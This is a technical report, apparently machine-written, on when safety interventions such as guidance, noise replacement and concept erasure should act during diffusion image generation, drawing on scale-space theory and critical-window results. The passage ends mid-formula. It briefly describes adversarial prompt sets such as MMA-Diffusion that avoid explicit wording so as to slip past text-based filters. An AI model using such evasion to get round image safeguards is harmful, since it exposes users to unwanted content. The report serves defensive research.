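# When safety interventions should act in step-by-step generation

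## How step-by-step generators work and where they can be steered

Diffusion models, the technique behind Stable Diffusion and many other image generators, start from random noise and use a neural network to remove a little of it at a time until a picture remains. Suppose a run takes 50 steps and the prompt, by design or by accident, leads towards a nude figure that the operator does not want to show. A safeguard can act at the start, in the middle, at the end or at every step. At step 1 the image is almost pure noise, so the safeguard has to rely on a guess about the final picture, and it may completely alter one that would have been harmless. By step 45 the figure is in place, and little can be done except blur it or discard the picture. Acting at every step takes more computation and keeps altering parts of the image that were harmless. The aim is to act at the steps where a safeguard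 removes the most unsafe content with the least damage to everything else.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) addressed this question early with a warm-up setting that keeps its safeguard off for the first steps. A long warm-up preserves the picture's composition, so the safeguard can correct only details.

### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, developers take a clean image x, draw random noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

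```
z = α·x + σ·ε
```

Here z is the noisy array and σ is the noise level, the standard deviation of the noise in it. The factor α shrinks the image as the noise grows; in the simplest version it stays at 1. The network receives z and σ and has to give back x. (Many networks predict ε instead, which comes to the same thing, since x = (z − σ·ε)/α.)

The network cannot get this exactly right, because many different clean images could lie behind the same z. Training penalises squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the mean. So the network learns to output an average of all the clean images that could lie behind z, each weighted by its probability given z. This average is the predicted clean sample, D(z) for short. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, derive it from Tweedie's formula:

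```
α·D(z) = z + σ²·∇ log p(z)
```

where p(z) is the probability density of noisy arrays at that noise level, and the gradient ∇ log p(z) points towards arrays that are more probable.

The effect of averaging is visible in a toy case where α = 1 and the training data consist of two equally common "images", the number −1 (a clothed figure) and the number +1 (a nude one). The predicted clean sample is then D(z) = tanh(z/σ²). At σ = 10 and z = 5 the prediction is 0.05, a nearly even blend of the two images. At σ = 0.5 and z = 1 it is 0.999, which is nearly all nude figure. A detector applied to the predicted clean sample at high noise therefore receives a mixture of possible images, which may not resemble any of them.

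Generation runs the process backwards. With α = 1, the basic loop is:

```
z ← random noise at the highest noise level, σ[0]
for i = 0 to N − 1:
    D ← predicted clean sample, given z, σ[i] and the prompt
    if step i lies in the active window:
        D ← D + correction from the safeguard
    z ← D + (σ[i+1] / σ[i]) · (z − D)
return z        (σ[N] = 0, so z now equals D)
```

Each pass through the loop is one denoising step, and the active window is the range of steps in which the safeguard is on. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) lists the noise levels for a 32-step run of Stable Diffusion XL as 14.61, 13.41, 12.28 and so on, down to 0.03 and then 0. Under the rule above, the first step moves z only 8% of the way towards D, and the last step moves it all the way. Correcting D at the first step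 therefore has a small direct effect, but every later prediction starts from the shifted z. Some samplers also add a little noise after each step. Stable Diffusion runs the loop on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

Other generators also work in steps. Flow models mix data and noise along a straight line, z = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, and the network learns the velocity along that line. *Exploring Diffusion and Flow Matching Under Generator Matching* (2024) points out that this mix is the noising formula above with α = 1 − t and σ = t. Masked text diffusion starts with every word replaced by a mask symbol and reveals some of the words at each step, so the share still masked corresponds to the noise level. Next-scale image models generate a tiny version of the picture first, then larger ones, one resolution per step. Ordinary language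 models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and do not go back to change it.

Papers number these steps in opposite directions. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) puts noise at t = 0 and finished data at t = 1, while diffusion papers put the data at 0. The flow paper *Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) uses both directions, counting down from 1 in its algorithm and up from 0 in its proof. In this report, "early" always means the start of generation, when noise is highest, and "late" means the end, when the output is almost clean.

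The first fifth of a run can also cover different noise levels in different models, because samplers space their steps differently. In one sampler that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use, the noise levels from 1.61 down to 0.19 take up 6 of 32 steps; in another, the narrower range from 1.02 to 0.34 takes up 75 of 250.

### Guidance and negative prompts

The correction in the loop usually takes the form of guidance, a term that pushes the prediction towards or away from something. Nearly all large image generators use classifier-free guidance to make the picture follow the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler extrapolates from the second to the first:

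```
D_guided = D(z) + w · (D(z | prompt) − D(z))
```

With weight w = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. Larger weights are meant to overshoot that prediction. If the prediction for some pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a weight of 5 gives 0.7.

A negative prompt is a text that names what should not appear, such as "nudity". Its prediction takes the place of the one without a prompt:

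```
D_guided = D(z | negative) + w · (D(z | prompt) − D(z | negative))
```

The sampler now extrapolates away from the unwanted content. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, write a variant that starts from D(z) and adds the same difference. Neither formula checks whether the picture is heading for nudity at all; the push is there in any case. Safe Latent Diffusion keeps ordinary guidance and subtracts a separate safety term:

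```
D_guided = D(z) + w · (D(z | prompt) − D(z)) − μ · (D(z | unsafe) − D(z))
```

The weight μ varies across elements of the latent and is zero wherever the prediction for the prompt exceeds the prediction for the unsafe concept by at least a set threshold. The method adds a third prediction to each step.

### Where a safeguard can act

Guidance is one of seven places at which an operator can intervene:

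1. The prompt. A classifier can refuse it, or the system can rewrite it or alter the vectors into which the text encoder converts it. Prompt classifiers and image checkers are the most common defences in deployed systems, according to *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026).
2. The starting noise. The same prompt gives different pictures from different noise, so a system can replace or adjust an unlucky draw before the first step.
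3. Guidance, with text as above or with example images to steer away from.
4. Internal activations, the intermediate values inside the network, which a method can edit while a step is under way.
5. The weights. Concept erasure changes them so that the model no longer generates a chosen concept. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain only the text encoder and leave the image network as it was.
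6. Stopping the run. A detector looks at the unfinished output and ends or restarts generation.
7. The finished output. Stable Diffusion comes with a classifier that withholds unsafe images, though Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that apparently ran the model without it.

Developers have to decide at which steps to apply guidance, edits to activations and stopping rules. They face a similar decision in retraining, because they can choose the noise levels at which to change the model's behaviour. A filter on the prompt or the finished picture doesn't require this decision, but it cannot correct a picture while it is being generated.

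### Measuring safety

An intervention counts as effective if it lowers the attack success rate (ASR), the share of outputs judged unsafe on prompts designed to elicit unsafe content. Most of the evidence concerns nudity, usually detected with NudeNet, an open-source detector of exposed body parts. Its results depend on settings that differ between papers. Kim and colleagues count an image as unsafe if NudeNet's probability of nudity exceeds 0.6. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 but also counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity.

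Whether a safeguard appears to work can depend on which body parts are counted. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports the NudeNet detector's counts for each body part in images from a next-scale model. Without a safeguard, the detector found 1,042 exposed parts, of which 711 were armpits, bellies and feet. After an erasure method named UCE edited the model's weights, the total fell to 646, but nearly all of the drop came from armpits (485 to 104). Exposed female breasts rose from 283 to 303, and exposed genitalia from 3 to 22.

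NudeNet also misses nude images and flags harmless ones. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested it on generated images with known content. Of the images it flagged, 99.6% were nude, but it found only 57% of the nude images. Q16, a broader classifier of harmful images, found under 6%. Farashah and colleagues found the opposite problem, false alarms. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images that the generator FLUX.1-dev produced for one set of attack prompts, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built for safety ratings, judged 11.5% of the same images unsafe. After erasure, many of the remaining alarms came from the shoulders and midriffs of clothed people. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that blur, male torsos and suits of armour also trigger false alarms.

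These findings are probably consistent. Liu and colleagues used clear cases, with images generated from prompts that ask for nudity and from the same prompts with that request removed. Models with a safeguard produce many unclear images. An ASR is therefore good for comparing two settings within one paper, with the same detector and prompts, but poor for comparing numbers across papers.

Even within one paper, a low ASR can mislead, because a ruined image contains no nudity. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that yes/no detectors often classify meaningless noise as safe. They instead use a vision-language model to sort outputs into four classes: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, and irrelevant to the prompt. This check is especially important in studies of timing, because a strong intervention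 at the wrong step can ruin an image, which a yes/no detector may then count as a success.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends as much on the prompts as on the detector. Kim and colleagues use three sets of adversarial prompts: Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts), UnlearnDiff (116) and MMA-Diffusion (1,000). In a set of 79, one image changes the ASR by 1.3 points. Safe Latent Diffusion let through 48.1% on Ring-A-Bell but 88.1% on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts are harder for a text-based defence to catch because they avoid explicit mention of nudity. Results also depend on the underlying model. With no added safeguard, the Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded on 79.7% of attempts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 30.4% with Stable Diffusion 3. None of these figures estimates how often ordinary users would see unsafe images. I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues drew from real users,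 comes closer, but they chose the prompts for their link to inappropriate content.

### Measuring damage

The least destructive intervention is the one that leaves the rest of the output as it would have been. Two common measures assess this only indirectly. FID passes generated and real images through a vision network and computes how far apart the statistics of the two sets are; lower is better. The CLIP score measures how similar an image and its prompt are in the shared representation of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts; higher is better. Kim and colleagues follow the usual practice of computing both on everyday captions from the COCO image collection. The results show whether the safeguard harms innocent requests, but not what happens to the rest of a picture when the safeguard has something to remove. The CLIP score also cannot show whether the removal worked, because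 its values for images with and without the unwanted content largely overlap, as Liu and colleagues found.

A more direct measure compares the output with the image that the same prompt and starting noise produce when the safeguard is off. LPIPS, a distance based on the features of a vision network, suits this comparison because it follows human judgements of similarity fairly well. A distance of zero would mean that the safeguard had changed nothing, so a lower distance is not always better. Liu and colleagues describe the ideal result as the original picture with only the unwanted content removed. For a nude figure on a beach, that means a large change to the figure and almost none to the beach, but an average over the whole image can be the same for a small change everywhere.

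## Why coarse structure appears before fine detail

A developer who wants to change the figure without changing the beach has to know at which noise levels each takes shape. Diffusion models usually form broad areas of light and colour first and texture last. Part of the explanation comes from scale-space theory, which computer-vision researchers developed in the 1980s to describe how blurring changes a signal. The rest comes from comparing the strength of the image with the strength of the noise at each level of detail.

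### Smoothing that creates nothing new

Objects exist only over a limited range of scales. Koenderink (1984), in *The Structure of Images*, gives the example of a treetop, which one looks for in a region about 10 metres across at a resolution of about 10 centimetres. It does not exist at the scale of a leaf or of the forest. A program analysing an unknown photograph cannot determine in advance which scale matters. Witkin (1983), in *Scale-Space Filtering*, therefore proposed keeping every scale by blurring the signal with Gaussian bell curves of all widths, from zero upwards, and studying all the results. This family of increasingly smooth versions is called the signal's scale-space.

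Witkin worked with one-dimensional signals, such as a waveform, and followed their inflection points (where the curve changes the direction it bends) from one width to the next. As the width decreases, a stretch between two of these points persists until a new pair appears inside it and splits it into three. These splits form a tree with the coarsest description at its root. The stretches that survived over a wide range of widths tended to be the ones people notice at first glance.

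Not every way of simplifying a signal is safe. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny (1994), in *Linear scale-space*, show a brain scan that acquires sharp block edges when a program shrinks it and then enlarges it by repeating pixels. The edges are not in the original. Koenderink ruled such artefacts out by requiring that every feature at a coarse scale have a cause at a finer one. If the blur must also treat all positions and directions alike, the brightness L has to obey the heat equation:

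```
∂L/∂t = ∂²L/∂x² + ∂²L/∂y²
```

Here t measures the amount of blur. The same equation describes heat spreading through a uniform plate, and its solution is the original image blurred with a Gaussian of width √(2t). The right-hand side is negative at the top of a bright spot and positive at the bottom of a dark one, so blurring dims the first and brightens the second. *Scale-space* (Lindeberg, 1996) describes a derivation that starts from this behaviour. If a peak may never grow as the blur increases, and two blurs in a row must equal one larger blur, then the heat equation follows under some continuity conditions.

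Blurring cannot increase the total number of light and dark spots in a one-dimensional signal, but it can in an image, contrary to another of Koenderink's statements. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny recount a counterexample, based on work by Lifshitz and Pizer, in which a narrow ridge climbs steadily from the top of one broad hill to the top of a higher one. The lower top is not a peak, because the ridge continues uphill from it. Blurring flattens the narrow ridge faster than the broad hills, so the lower top eventually becomes a peak.

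Computing a whole scale-space takes a lot of computation, so engineers have long used related methods that need less. Each level of a pyramid is a slightly blurred copy of the previous one at half the width and height. Subtracting neighbouring levels, after bringing them to the same size, isolates the detail in one range of scales. Next-scale image models generate an image through a similar series of resolutions, from lowest to highest. Wavelets describe a signal as a sum of shifted and stretched copies of one short wave, which records both where a detail lies in the picture and how fine it is.

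### Blurring the image and blurring the density

Scale-space theory enters diffusion in two ways. The direct way is to replace the noise with blur. In *Generative Modelling with Inverse Heat Dissipation*, Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022) ran the heat equation on training images until each colour channel was almost flat, then trained a network to undo the blur a little at a time. A blur of width b multiplies the amplitude of a wave that repeats f times across an image of width W by exp(−2π²f²b²/W²). When b is one sixteenth of the image width, a wave with one cycle keeps 93% of its amplitude, a wave with four cycles keeps 29%, and a wave with eight keeps less than 1%.

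Blurring alone would not give a generator, because the heat equation is deterministic and each blurred image would have only one original. Rissanen and colleagues therefore add a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Images whose blurred versions differ by much less than that become practically indistinguishable, so a blurred image has many plausible originals. To generate an image, the program takes a heavily blurred training image, adds noise, and then alternates between deblurring it with the network and adding a little fresh noise. The same blurred image can therefore lead to different pictures. This model produces coarse structure before fine detail by design, because it generates images by reversing the blur.

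Stable Diffusion and similar models add noise to their training images rather than blurring them, and this smooths the probability density. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, or one point in a space with that many dimensions. The training data form a cloud of such points. Adding Gaussian noise to each picture spreads its point into a bell-shaped blob, so the density of noisy pictures is the original density blurred with a Gaussian of width σ (taking α = 1). The heat equation therefore still applies, but it acts in the space of all possible pictures rather than across a single picture.

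Peter (2023), in *Generalised Scale-Space Properties for Probabilistic Diffusion Models*, proved that these densities form a scale-space in a generalised sense. A second paper, Peter's *Generalised Diffusion Probabilistic Scale-Spaces* (2023), extends the proofs to further noise schedules and to models that blur, including inverse heat dissipation. Three of the properties have close counterparts in the classical theory:

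- Noise added in two stages is equivalent to noise added in one. With α = 1, a dose of σ = 3 followed by a dose of σ = 4 gives σ = 5, because the variances add.
- The uncertainty about the noisy picture, given the clean one, grows with every step. This growth takes the place of the vanishing detail in a blurred image.
- In the usual schedules, where α shrinks towards zero, the process ends in pure Gaussian noise whatever the training data were. A classical scale-space ends in a flat image.

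A fourth property limits what the other three can explain. Noising acts on each pixel separately, so shuffling a picture's pixels and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then shuffling. The process does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, but a coarse pattern is one in which nearby pixels resemble each other. Noising alone therefore cannot produce the coarse-to-fine order, which must depend on the statistics of the pictures. Peter notes that the shuffling property does not in general carry over to generation, because the network's output depends on how the pixels are arranged.

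### Merging and splitting peaks

Smoothing a density does explain why a run must settle on one alternative as it proceeds. In the toy case with two equally common images, −1 (clothed) and +1 (nude), the predicted clean sample was D(z) = tanh(z/σ²). By Tweedie's formula, the slope of the density is zero exactly where D(z) = z. At σ = 0.5 the density has peaks very close to −1 and +1. At σ = 0.9 the peaks are at about −0.70 and +0.70, and at σ = 1 they merge into a single peak at zero. Generation goes through these stages in reverse, so one peak splits into two as σ falls below 1.

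Bozorgnia (2026) proved a general version of this in *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem*. The density has a single peak once σ exceeds half the largest distance between any two data points. This threshold is exactly 1 in the toy case. For well-separated clusters of radius r, the density also has exactly one peak per cluster over a range of noise levels starting at 2r.

Between those two regimes, the number of peaks can go up as well as down. Carreira-Perpiñán and Williams (2003), in *An isotropic Gaussian mixture can have more modes than components*, describe an example from the mathematician J. J. Duistermaat. Three equally common data points lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 1 from the centre. Below σ = 0.7071 the density has three peaks. Between 0.7071 and 0.7391 it also has a fourth, very flat peak at the centre, and above 0.7391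 only the central peak remains. The four-peak range is narrow, and it disappears if the points are moved more than slightly out of place. It is wider for the corresponding figures in higher dimensions, reaching a maximum width of 0.28 in about 700 dimensions.

Clusters of real images are unlikely to be round, and clusters that aren't round can produce more extra peaks. *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities* (2026) reviews results showing that two elongated Gaussian clusters that cross at an angle can have three peaks in the plane, and that two clusters in d dimensions can have as many as d + 1. A tree in which "person" splits into "clothed" and "nude", and each of those splits again, is therefore a useful picture of generation, but generation is not guaranteed to follow it.

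### Image power against noise power

The density argument shows that alternatives separate as the noise falls, but we need the spectrum of natural images to show that alternatives about layout separate before those about texture.

Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark. A wave with a frequency of f cycles per image repeats f times across the picture, so low frequencies carry the layout and high frequencies the fine detail. The power at a frequency is the average squared strength of its waves. In photographs it falls steeply as the frequency rises, roughly as A/f², where the constant A depends on the overall contrast. Gaussian noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same power, σ², at every frequency. Rissanen and colleagues showed that the two powers add on average when noise is added to an image. The image therefore stands out from the noise only where

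```
A / f²  >  σ²        that is, where        f  <  √A / σ
```

Suppose that √A = 64. At σ = 64, only waves with up to one cycle per image stand out, which is enough to show that the left side is darker than the right. At σ = 1, the limit is 64 cycles per image. Each halving of σ doubles the limit, revealing one more octave (a doubling of frequency).

The limit is gradual. If the waves' strengths are independent and follow bell curves, the predicted clean sample contains each wave at, on average, a fraction A/(A + f²σ²) of its true strength. The last column of the table shows this fraction for a wave with eight cycles.

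| σ | Highest frequency above the noise (cycles per image) | Length of that wave in a 512-pixel image | Share of an 8-cycle wave in the predicted clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 512 pixels | 2% |
| 32 | 2 | 256 pixels | 6% |
| 16 | 4 | 128 pixels | 20% |
| 8 | 8 | 64 pixels | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 32 pixels | 80% |
| 2 | 32 | 16 pixels | 94% |
| 1 | 64 | 8 pixels | 98% |

The wave grows from 20% to 80% of its full strength as σ falls by a factor of four. This also explains why the predicted clean sample looks blurred early in a run, because averaging over all possible pictures cancels the waves that the noise still hides. Real images don't fully fit the bell-curve assumption because their waves line up to form edges, and a trained network can use this to predict some detail sooner than the formula implies.

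In models where α shrinks the image, the ratio σ/α replaces σ. For a flow model, with α = 1 − t and σ = t, the ratio is t/(1 − t). It halves between t = 0.9 and t = 0.82, then twice more before t = 0.5, so equal intervals of t do not reveal equal numbers of octaves. The Stable Diffusion XL run described earlier, with noise levels from 14.61 to 0.03, spans almost nine halvings.

### Measurements in current models

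The machine-learning researcher Sander Dieleman gave this account its best-known name in an essay, *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*. An autoregressive model generates a sequence in order, each element given the ones before it. On this view, a diffusion model does something similar with frequencies, from low to high, although neighbouring ones overlap. In *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, Xiao, Yariv and colleagues (2026) found that the premise also holds for the compressed latents on which most large generators work. In both image and video models, the latents' power falls steeply with frequency, much as it does in photographs, where it typically falls as 1/f² to 1/f³. The exponent affects how quickly finer detail appears as noise decreases. Halving σ multiplies the highest visible frequency by 2 at 1/f², but by only about 1.6 at 1/f³.

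Xiao and colleagues also tested the idea by running the early steps at low resolution, since full resolution should be unnecessary there if fine detail is still pure noise. For each frequency, they derived the point at which the model's best prediction begins to differ from noise by more than a chosen tolerance, and they kept the resolution low until the finer frequencies reached that point. On the image generator FLUX.1-dev, with one change of resolution, this was 1.66 times as fast as an ordinary 50-step run. ImageReward, a learned score of overall quality, fell from 1.095 to 1.049, and GenEval, a test of whether the picture matches the prompt, fell from 0.698 to 0.654. At higher speeds, the method did better on ImageReward than simply taking fewer steps (1.059 against 0.981 for an ordinary 10-step run, which was also slower). The losses are small enough to support the theory, though the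 drop in GenEval suggests that full resolution in the early steps has some benefit.

A more direct measurement comes from Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026), in *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*. At every step they took the predicted clean sample, split it into frequency bands, and compared each band with the same band of the output that the run eventually produced:

```
progress = 1 − |final band − predicted band|² / |final band|²
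```

Low bands approached 1 early in the run. High bands rose gradually and reached 1 only at the very end.

This index shows when the model's prediction of a band becomes correct, but the band may be determined earlier. If the sampler adds no noise during the run, the starting noise determines the entire image, including fine detail. Davidson and colleagues found that the initial noise resembled the final image across the whole spectrum, and that noise injected into a frequency band during a run affected the same band of the final image. So a safeguard that replaces the starting noise will change texture as well as layout, even though no texture is visible for most of the run.

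### Whether the order is necessary

The spectral argument has two premises, a falling image spectrum and a flat noise spectrum. Neither is a law of generation.

The order in which structure appears depends on the training data. If every frequency had the same power, all of them would emerge from the noise together. Peter's shuffling property means that the noising process stays the same if we apply one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every training image. The same patterns still emerge first, but they are now scattered over the picture and no longer look coarse. Whatever varies most across the training data emerges first. In photographs that is the layout, but in a collection of fabric samples or pages of print it might well be something finer.

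The second premise is the developer's choice. If the noise's power also fell as 1/f², the ratio of noise to image would be the same at every frequency, and coarse structure would no longer appear before fine detail. Davidson and colleagues mention EqualSNR (for equal signal-to-noise ratio) as a formally grounded example of a process that treats frequencies differently, and Peter describes a blurring model by Hoogeboom and Salimans in which each frequency fades at its own rate. Inverse heat dissipation instead imposes the coarse-to-fine order more strictly than ordinary noise does.

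There is some evidence that the coarse-to-fine order suits images, but the case that it is necessary is weak. Rissanen and colleagues regard the order as a helpful built-in bias and were inspired by the success of other coarse-to-fine methods. Davidson and colleagues used it to improve image quality. When they directed the noise added during sampling towards the bands that were still unsettled, the FID of one ImageNet model fell from 8.26 to 6.27. But that model was trained to follow the order, so the gain does not show that a model trained without it would do worse. This matters less for the timing of safeguards, because an operator usually starts from a finished model trained with flat noise, and Davidson and colleagues point out that changing the noising process means costly retraining. An operator who adopts a model trained on unusual data or with unusual noise should measure the order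 again.

### Frequency is not meaning

A more serious difficulty for safety is that frequency measures a pattern's size, not its importance. Witkin wrote in 1983 that the physical processes behind a signal act at many scales, "none intrinsically more interesting or important than another". For example, a 512-pixel picture might show a person wearing a badge with an extremist symbol, drawn with strokes and gaps each 4 pixels wide. One stroke and one gap span 8 pixels, or 64 cycles per image. In the worked example, average detail of that size stays below the noise until σ = 1. The harmless horizon behind the wearer stands out from about σ = 64. A rule that puts all the effort into the first steps would change the horizon before the symbol could be detected.

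In a nude image, the pose and the large areas of skin colour are coarse, while the body parts that a detector such as NudeNet counts are finer. Even a single sharp edge contains waves of every length, with power that falls as 1/f², so its rough position emerges early and its exact course late. The formula describes an average over many pictures, so a high-contrast detail, such as black lettering on a white sign, has more power than the average at its frequency and emerges sooner.

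Waves extend across the whole picture, so correcting one frequency band changes it everywhere, on the beach as well as on the figure. Wavelets or a mask of the target region can confine the correction to one place, but only once the target is distinct enough to locate.

Coarse structure can still make a fine detail more or less likely long before the detail is visible. A large skin-coloured shape on a bed makes nudity more likely even when the image is too noisy to show any anatomy, and changing that shape early may prevent the detail from forming. The badge is different because portraits with and without the symbol can share the same layout down to quite fine scales.

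## When a choice between alternatives becomes hard to reverse

Whether a figure is nude and whether a badge carries an extremist symbol are choices between alternatives. At high noise, a run can still be pushed towards either alternative, but near the end it almost never switches. The steps in between are the critical window. Several groups have calculated where it lies, and a case small enough to work out by hand shows most of their findings.

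### Two possible outcomes

Suppose the finished output is a single number. Half the outputs are safe and lie around −4, and the other half are unsafe and lie around +4. Each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Noise of level σ (with α = 1) widens both curves to a standard deviation of s = √(1 + σ²). The density has two peaks only when s is less than 4, so during generation one peak splits into two when σ falls to √15, or about 3.9.

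The odds that a noisy state x came from an unsafe output rather than a safe one are

```
ln [ P(unsafe | x) / P(safe | x) ]  =  8x / (1 + σ²)
```

At σ = 10, a state of x = 3 gives log-odds of 0.24, which is a 56% chance of "unsafe". At σ = 1, a state of x = 4 gives log-odds of 16, or odds of about nine million to one.

Now take a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise during the run. By symmetry, a run at exactly x = 0 stays there, and no other run can cross that point. Every run with x above 0 therefore ends unsafe. If a safeguard pushes the state down by an amount a, it rescues the runs that lie between 0 and a. As a share of all runs heading for the unsafe outcome, these are

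```
Φ((a − 4)/s) − Φ((−a − 4)/s)
```

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below v. A push of 0.3σ rescues 22% of these runs at σ = 10 but only 0.3% at σ = 1. The table adds a random sampler, which injects fresh noise after each step, and a push of constant size.

| σ | Push of 0.3σ, deterministic sampler | Push of 0.3σ, random sampler | Push of 3, deterministic sampler |
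|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23% | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 22% | 10% | 22% |
| 4 | 14% | 13% | 36% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 24% |

Acting early looks much better in the second column only because pushes are measured in units of σ. A push of 0.3σ is ten times as large at σ = 10 as at σ = 1. With a constant push of 3, pushing in the middle of the run works best, and pushing at σ = 1 works slightly better than at σ = 10.

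Which measure applies depends on which quantity the safeguard corrects. In the basic loop given earlier, a correction to the predicted clean sample D moves the state by that correction times (1 − σ[i+1]/σ[i]). If each noise level is the same fraction of the one before, this factor stays constant, so the last column applies. A correction to the predicted noise is multiplied by σ when D is computed, so the second column applies. Two safeguards with the same constant "strength" can therefore work best at different times.

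With the random sampler, the push works best near the noise level at which the peaks separate. The noise added later drowns out a very early push, and after the peaks have moved apart, a small push can no longer move a sample to the other peak.

### What "decided" means when nothing is random

The prompt and starting noise fix the result of a deterministic run, so its outcome is not random even before the critical window. "Decided" therefore has to mean that the outcome resists perturbation. At σ = 10 and x = 3, a run always ends unsafe with the deterministic sampler but does so 56% of the time with an ideal random sampler, even though both samplers can use the same network and produce the same overall distribution of outputs.

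You can't tell the fixed outcome from the network's prediction either. At σ = 10 and x = 3, the network predicts an ambiguous clean sample of 0.5, although the deterministic run from that state ends at about 3.2.

This also affects how researchers can measure a window. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, copy an unfinished output, complete both copies independently, and check whether they end in the same class. This test needs a random sampler, because a deterministic one would give two identical results. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, instead add fresh noise to a finished output, up to a chosen level, and generate again from there. The noise perturbs the output, so their test works with either kind of sampler. They expect it to give somewhat different thresholds from the copying test, because adding noise can itself change a feature.

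### Symmetry breaking and the speciation time

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, compare the choice to a phase transition. A cooling magnet ends up pointing in one direction even though the physical laws favour none. The paper's simplest case uses a random sampler on the earlier toy data, −1 and +1. At high noise, the sampler pulls every state towards the centre. When α reaches √(√2 − 1), or about 0.64, the centre starts to repel states. Random fluctuations well before that point die out, those near it grow, and those well after it fade as the state returns to the nearer data point. Which data point the sampler reaches therefore depends almost entirely on the noise around the critical time, as in the third column of the table.

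This threshold corresponds to a ratio σ/α of 1.19, although the peaks of the density separate at 1. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, explain the difference. For two outcomes at −m and +m, the peaks separate when σ/α = m under any sampler, but the point where the centre begins to repel depends on the sampler and the noise schedule, so the data alone do not determine a single critical step. With m = 1 and the schedule in their illustration, their formulas give a repulsion point of 1.11 for the random sampler and 1.41 for the deterministic one.

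Biroli and colleagues call the moment of commitment speciation, by analogy with evolution, and give a formula for it that requires only the training data. In the noising process they study, α = e^(−t) and the noise has variance 1 − e^(−2t), so t grows with the amount of noise. Let Λ be the variance of the clean data along the direction in which they vary most. At time t, the data contribute Λ·e^(−2t) to the variance in that direction, and the noise contributes nearly 1. The noise hides the class once the two are about equal, which gives the speciation time t_S:

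```
Λ · e^(−2·t_S) = 1        that is,        t_S = ½ · ln Λ
```

As a noise level, this is σ/α = √(Λ − 1), roughly the standard deviation of the data along their main direction. In the worked example, Λ = 16 + 1 = 17, so the formula gives 4.0, close to the 3.9 at which the peaks separate. Biroli and colleagues note that the choice of 1 on the right-hand side is a convention; another number of similar size would work as well.

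The formula predicted the transition well when Biroli and colleagues tested networks trained on pairs of image classes. For pictures of pandas and seashores, Λ was 3.05 at a width of 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 pixels, which puts speciation at σ/α of about 1.4 and 3.3. The noise levels measured for a window at one resolution may therefore not apply at another.

A larger limitation for safety is that the formula finds only the most prominent division in the data, and nudity or an extremist symbol may account for little of the total variance. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a criterion, due to Achilli and colleagues, that applies to any classes that remain distinguishable under a little noise. It places speciation where the average evidence for the true class is about as large as the variation in that evidence between samples. In the worked example,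 the evidence is the log-odds, which has an average of 32/s² and a standard deviation of 8/s for states that come from unsafe outputs. The two are equal at s = 4, which again gives σ = 3.9.

### Theorems about the window

These calculations use methods from theoretical physics that are accurate but not fully rigorous, whereas Li and Chen proved bounds. Suppose a model generates a picture of a brown cat, which belongs to a small group (brown cats) within a larger one (cats). If we add noise to the picture and generate again, too little noise gives another brown cat and too much can give any picture. There may be a range in between that gives a cat of any colour.

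For bell-shaped groups of unit width, the lower end of this range of t depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and the upper end mainly on the logarithm of the smallest distance between cats and everything else. Since σ/α is close to e^t at high noise, the noise has to be large compared with the differences among cats but small compared with the difference between cats and other pictures. If cats differ from each other as much as they differ from dogs, the theorem guarantees no such range.

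Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, proved a more general result with a much shorter argument. It applies to any generator that reverses a gradual loss of information, including masked diffusion and ordinary language models. Differences between distributions are measured by the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let A be the small group and B the larger group that contains it, and suppose that at some noise level

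- noisy samples from A and noisy samples from B are at most ε apart, and
- noisy samples from B and noisy samples from everything outside B are at least 1 − ε² apart.

Then outputs that start in A and go through noising and regeneration are distributed like B, to within

```
ε · (1 + max(1, W) / √2)
```

where W is the total probability of everything outside B divided by the probability of B.

The proof has two steps. First, noisy samples from A and B are nearly indistinguishable, and applying the same generator to both cannot make them more different. Second, noisy samples from B hardly overlap with the rest, so the generator will rarely turn one into a sample outside B. Applying the theorem at two noise levels gives the critical window. Before the window, a run is committed to B but could still become any member of it, and after the window it is committed to A.

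For two bell curves of unit width in any number of dimensions, centred at −μ and +μ, Li and colleagues find that the window runs

```
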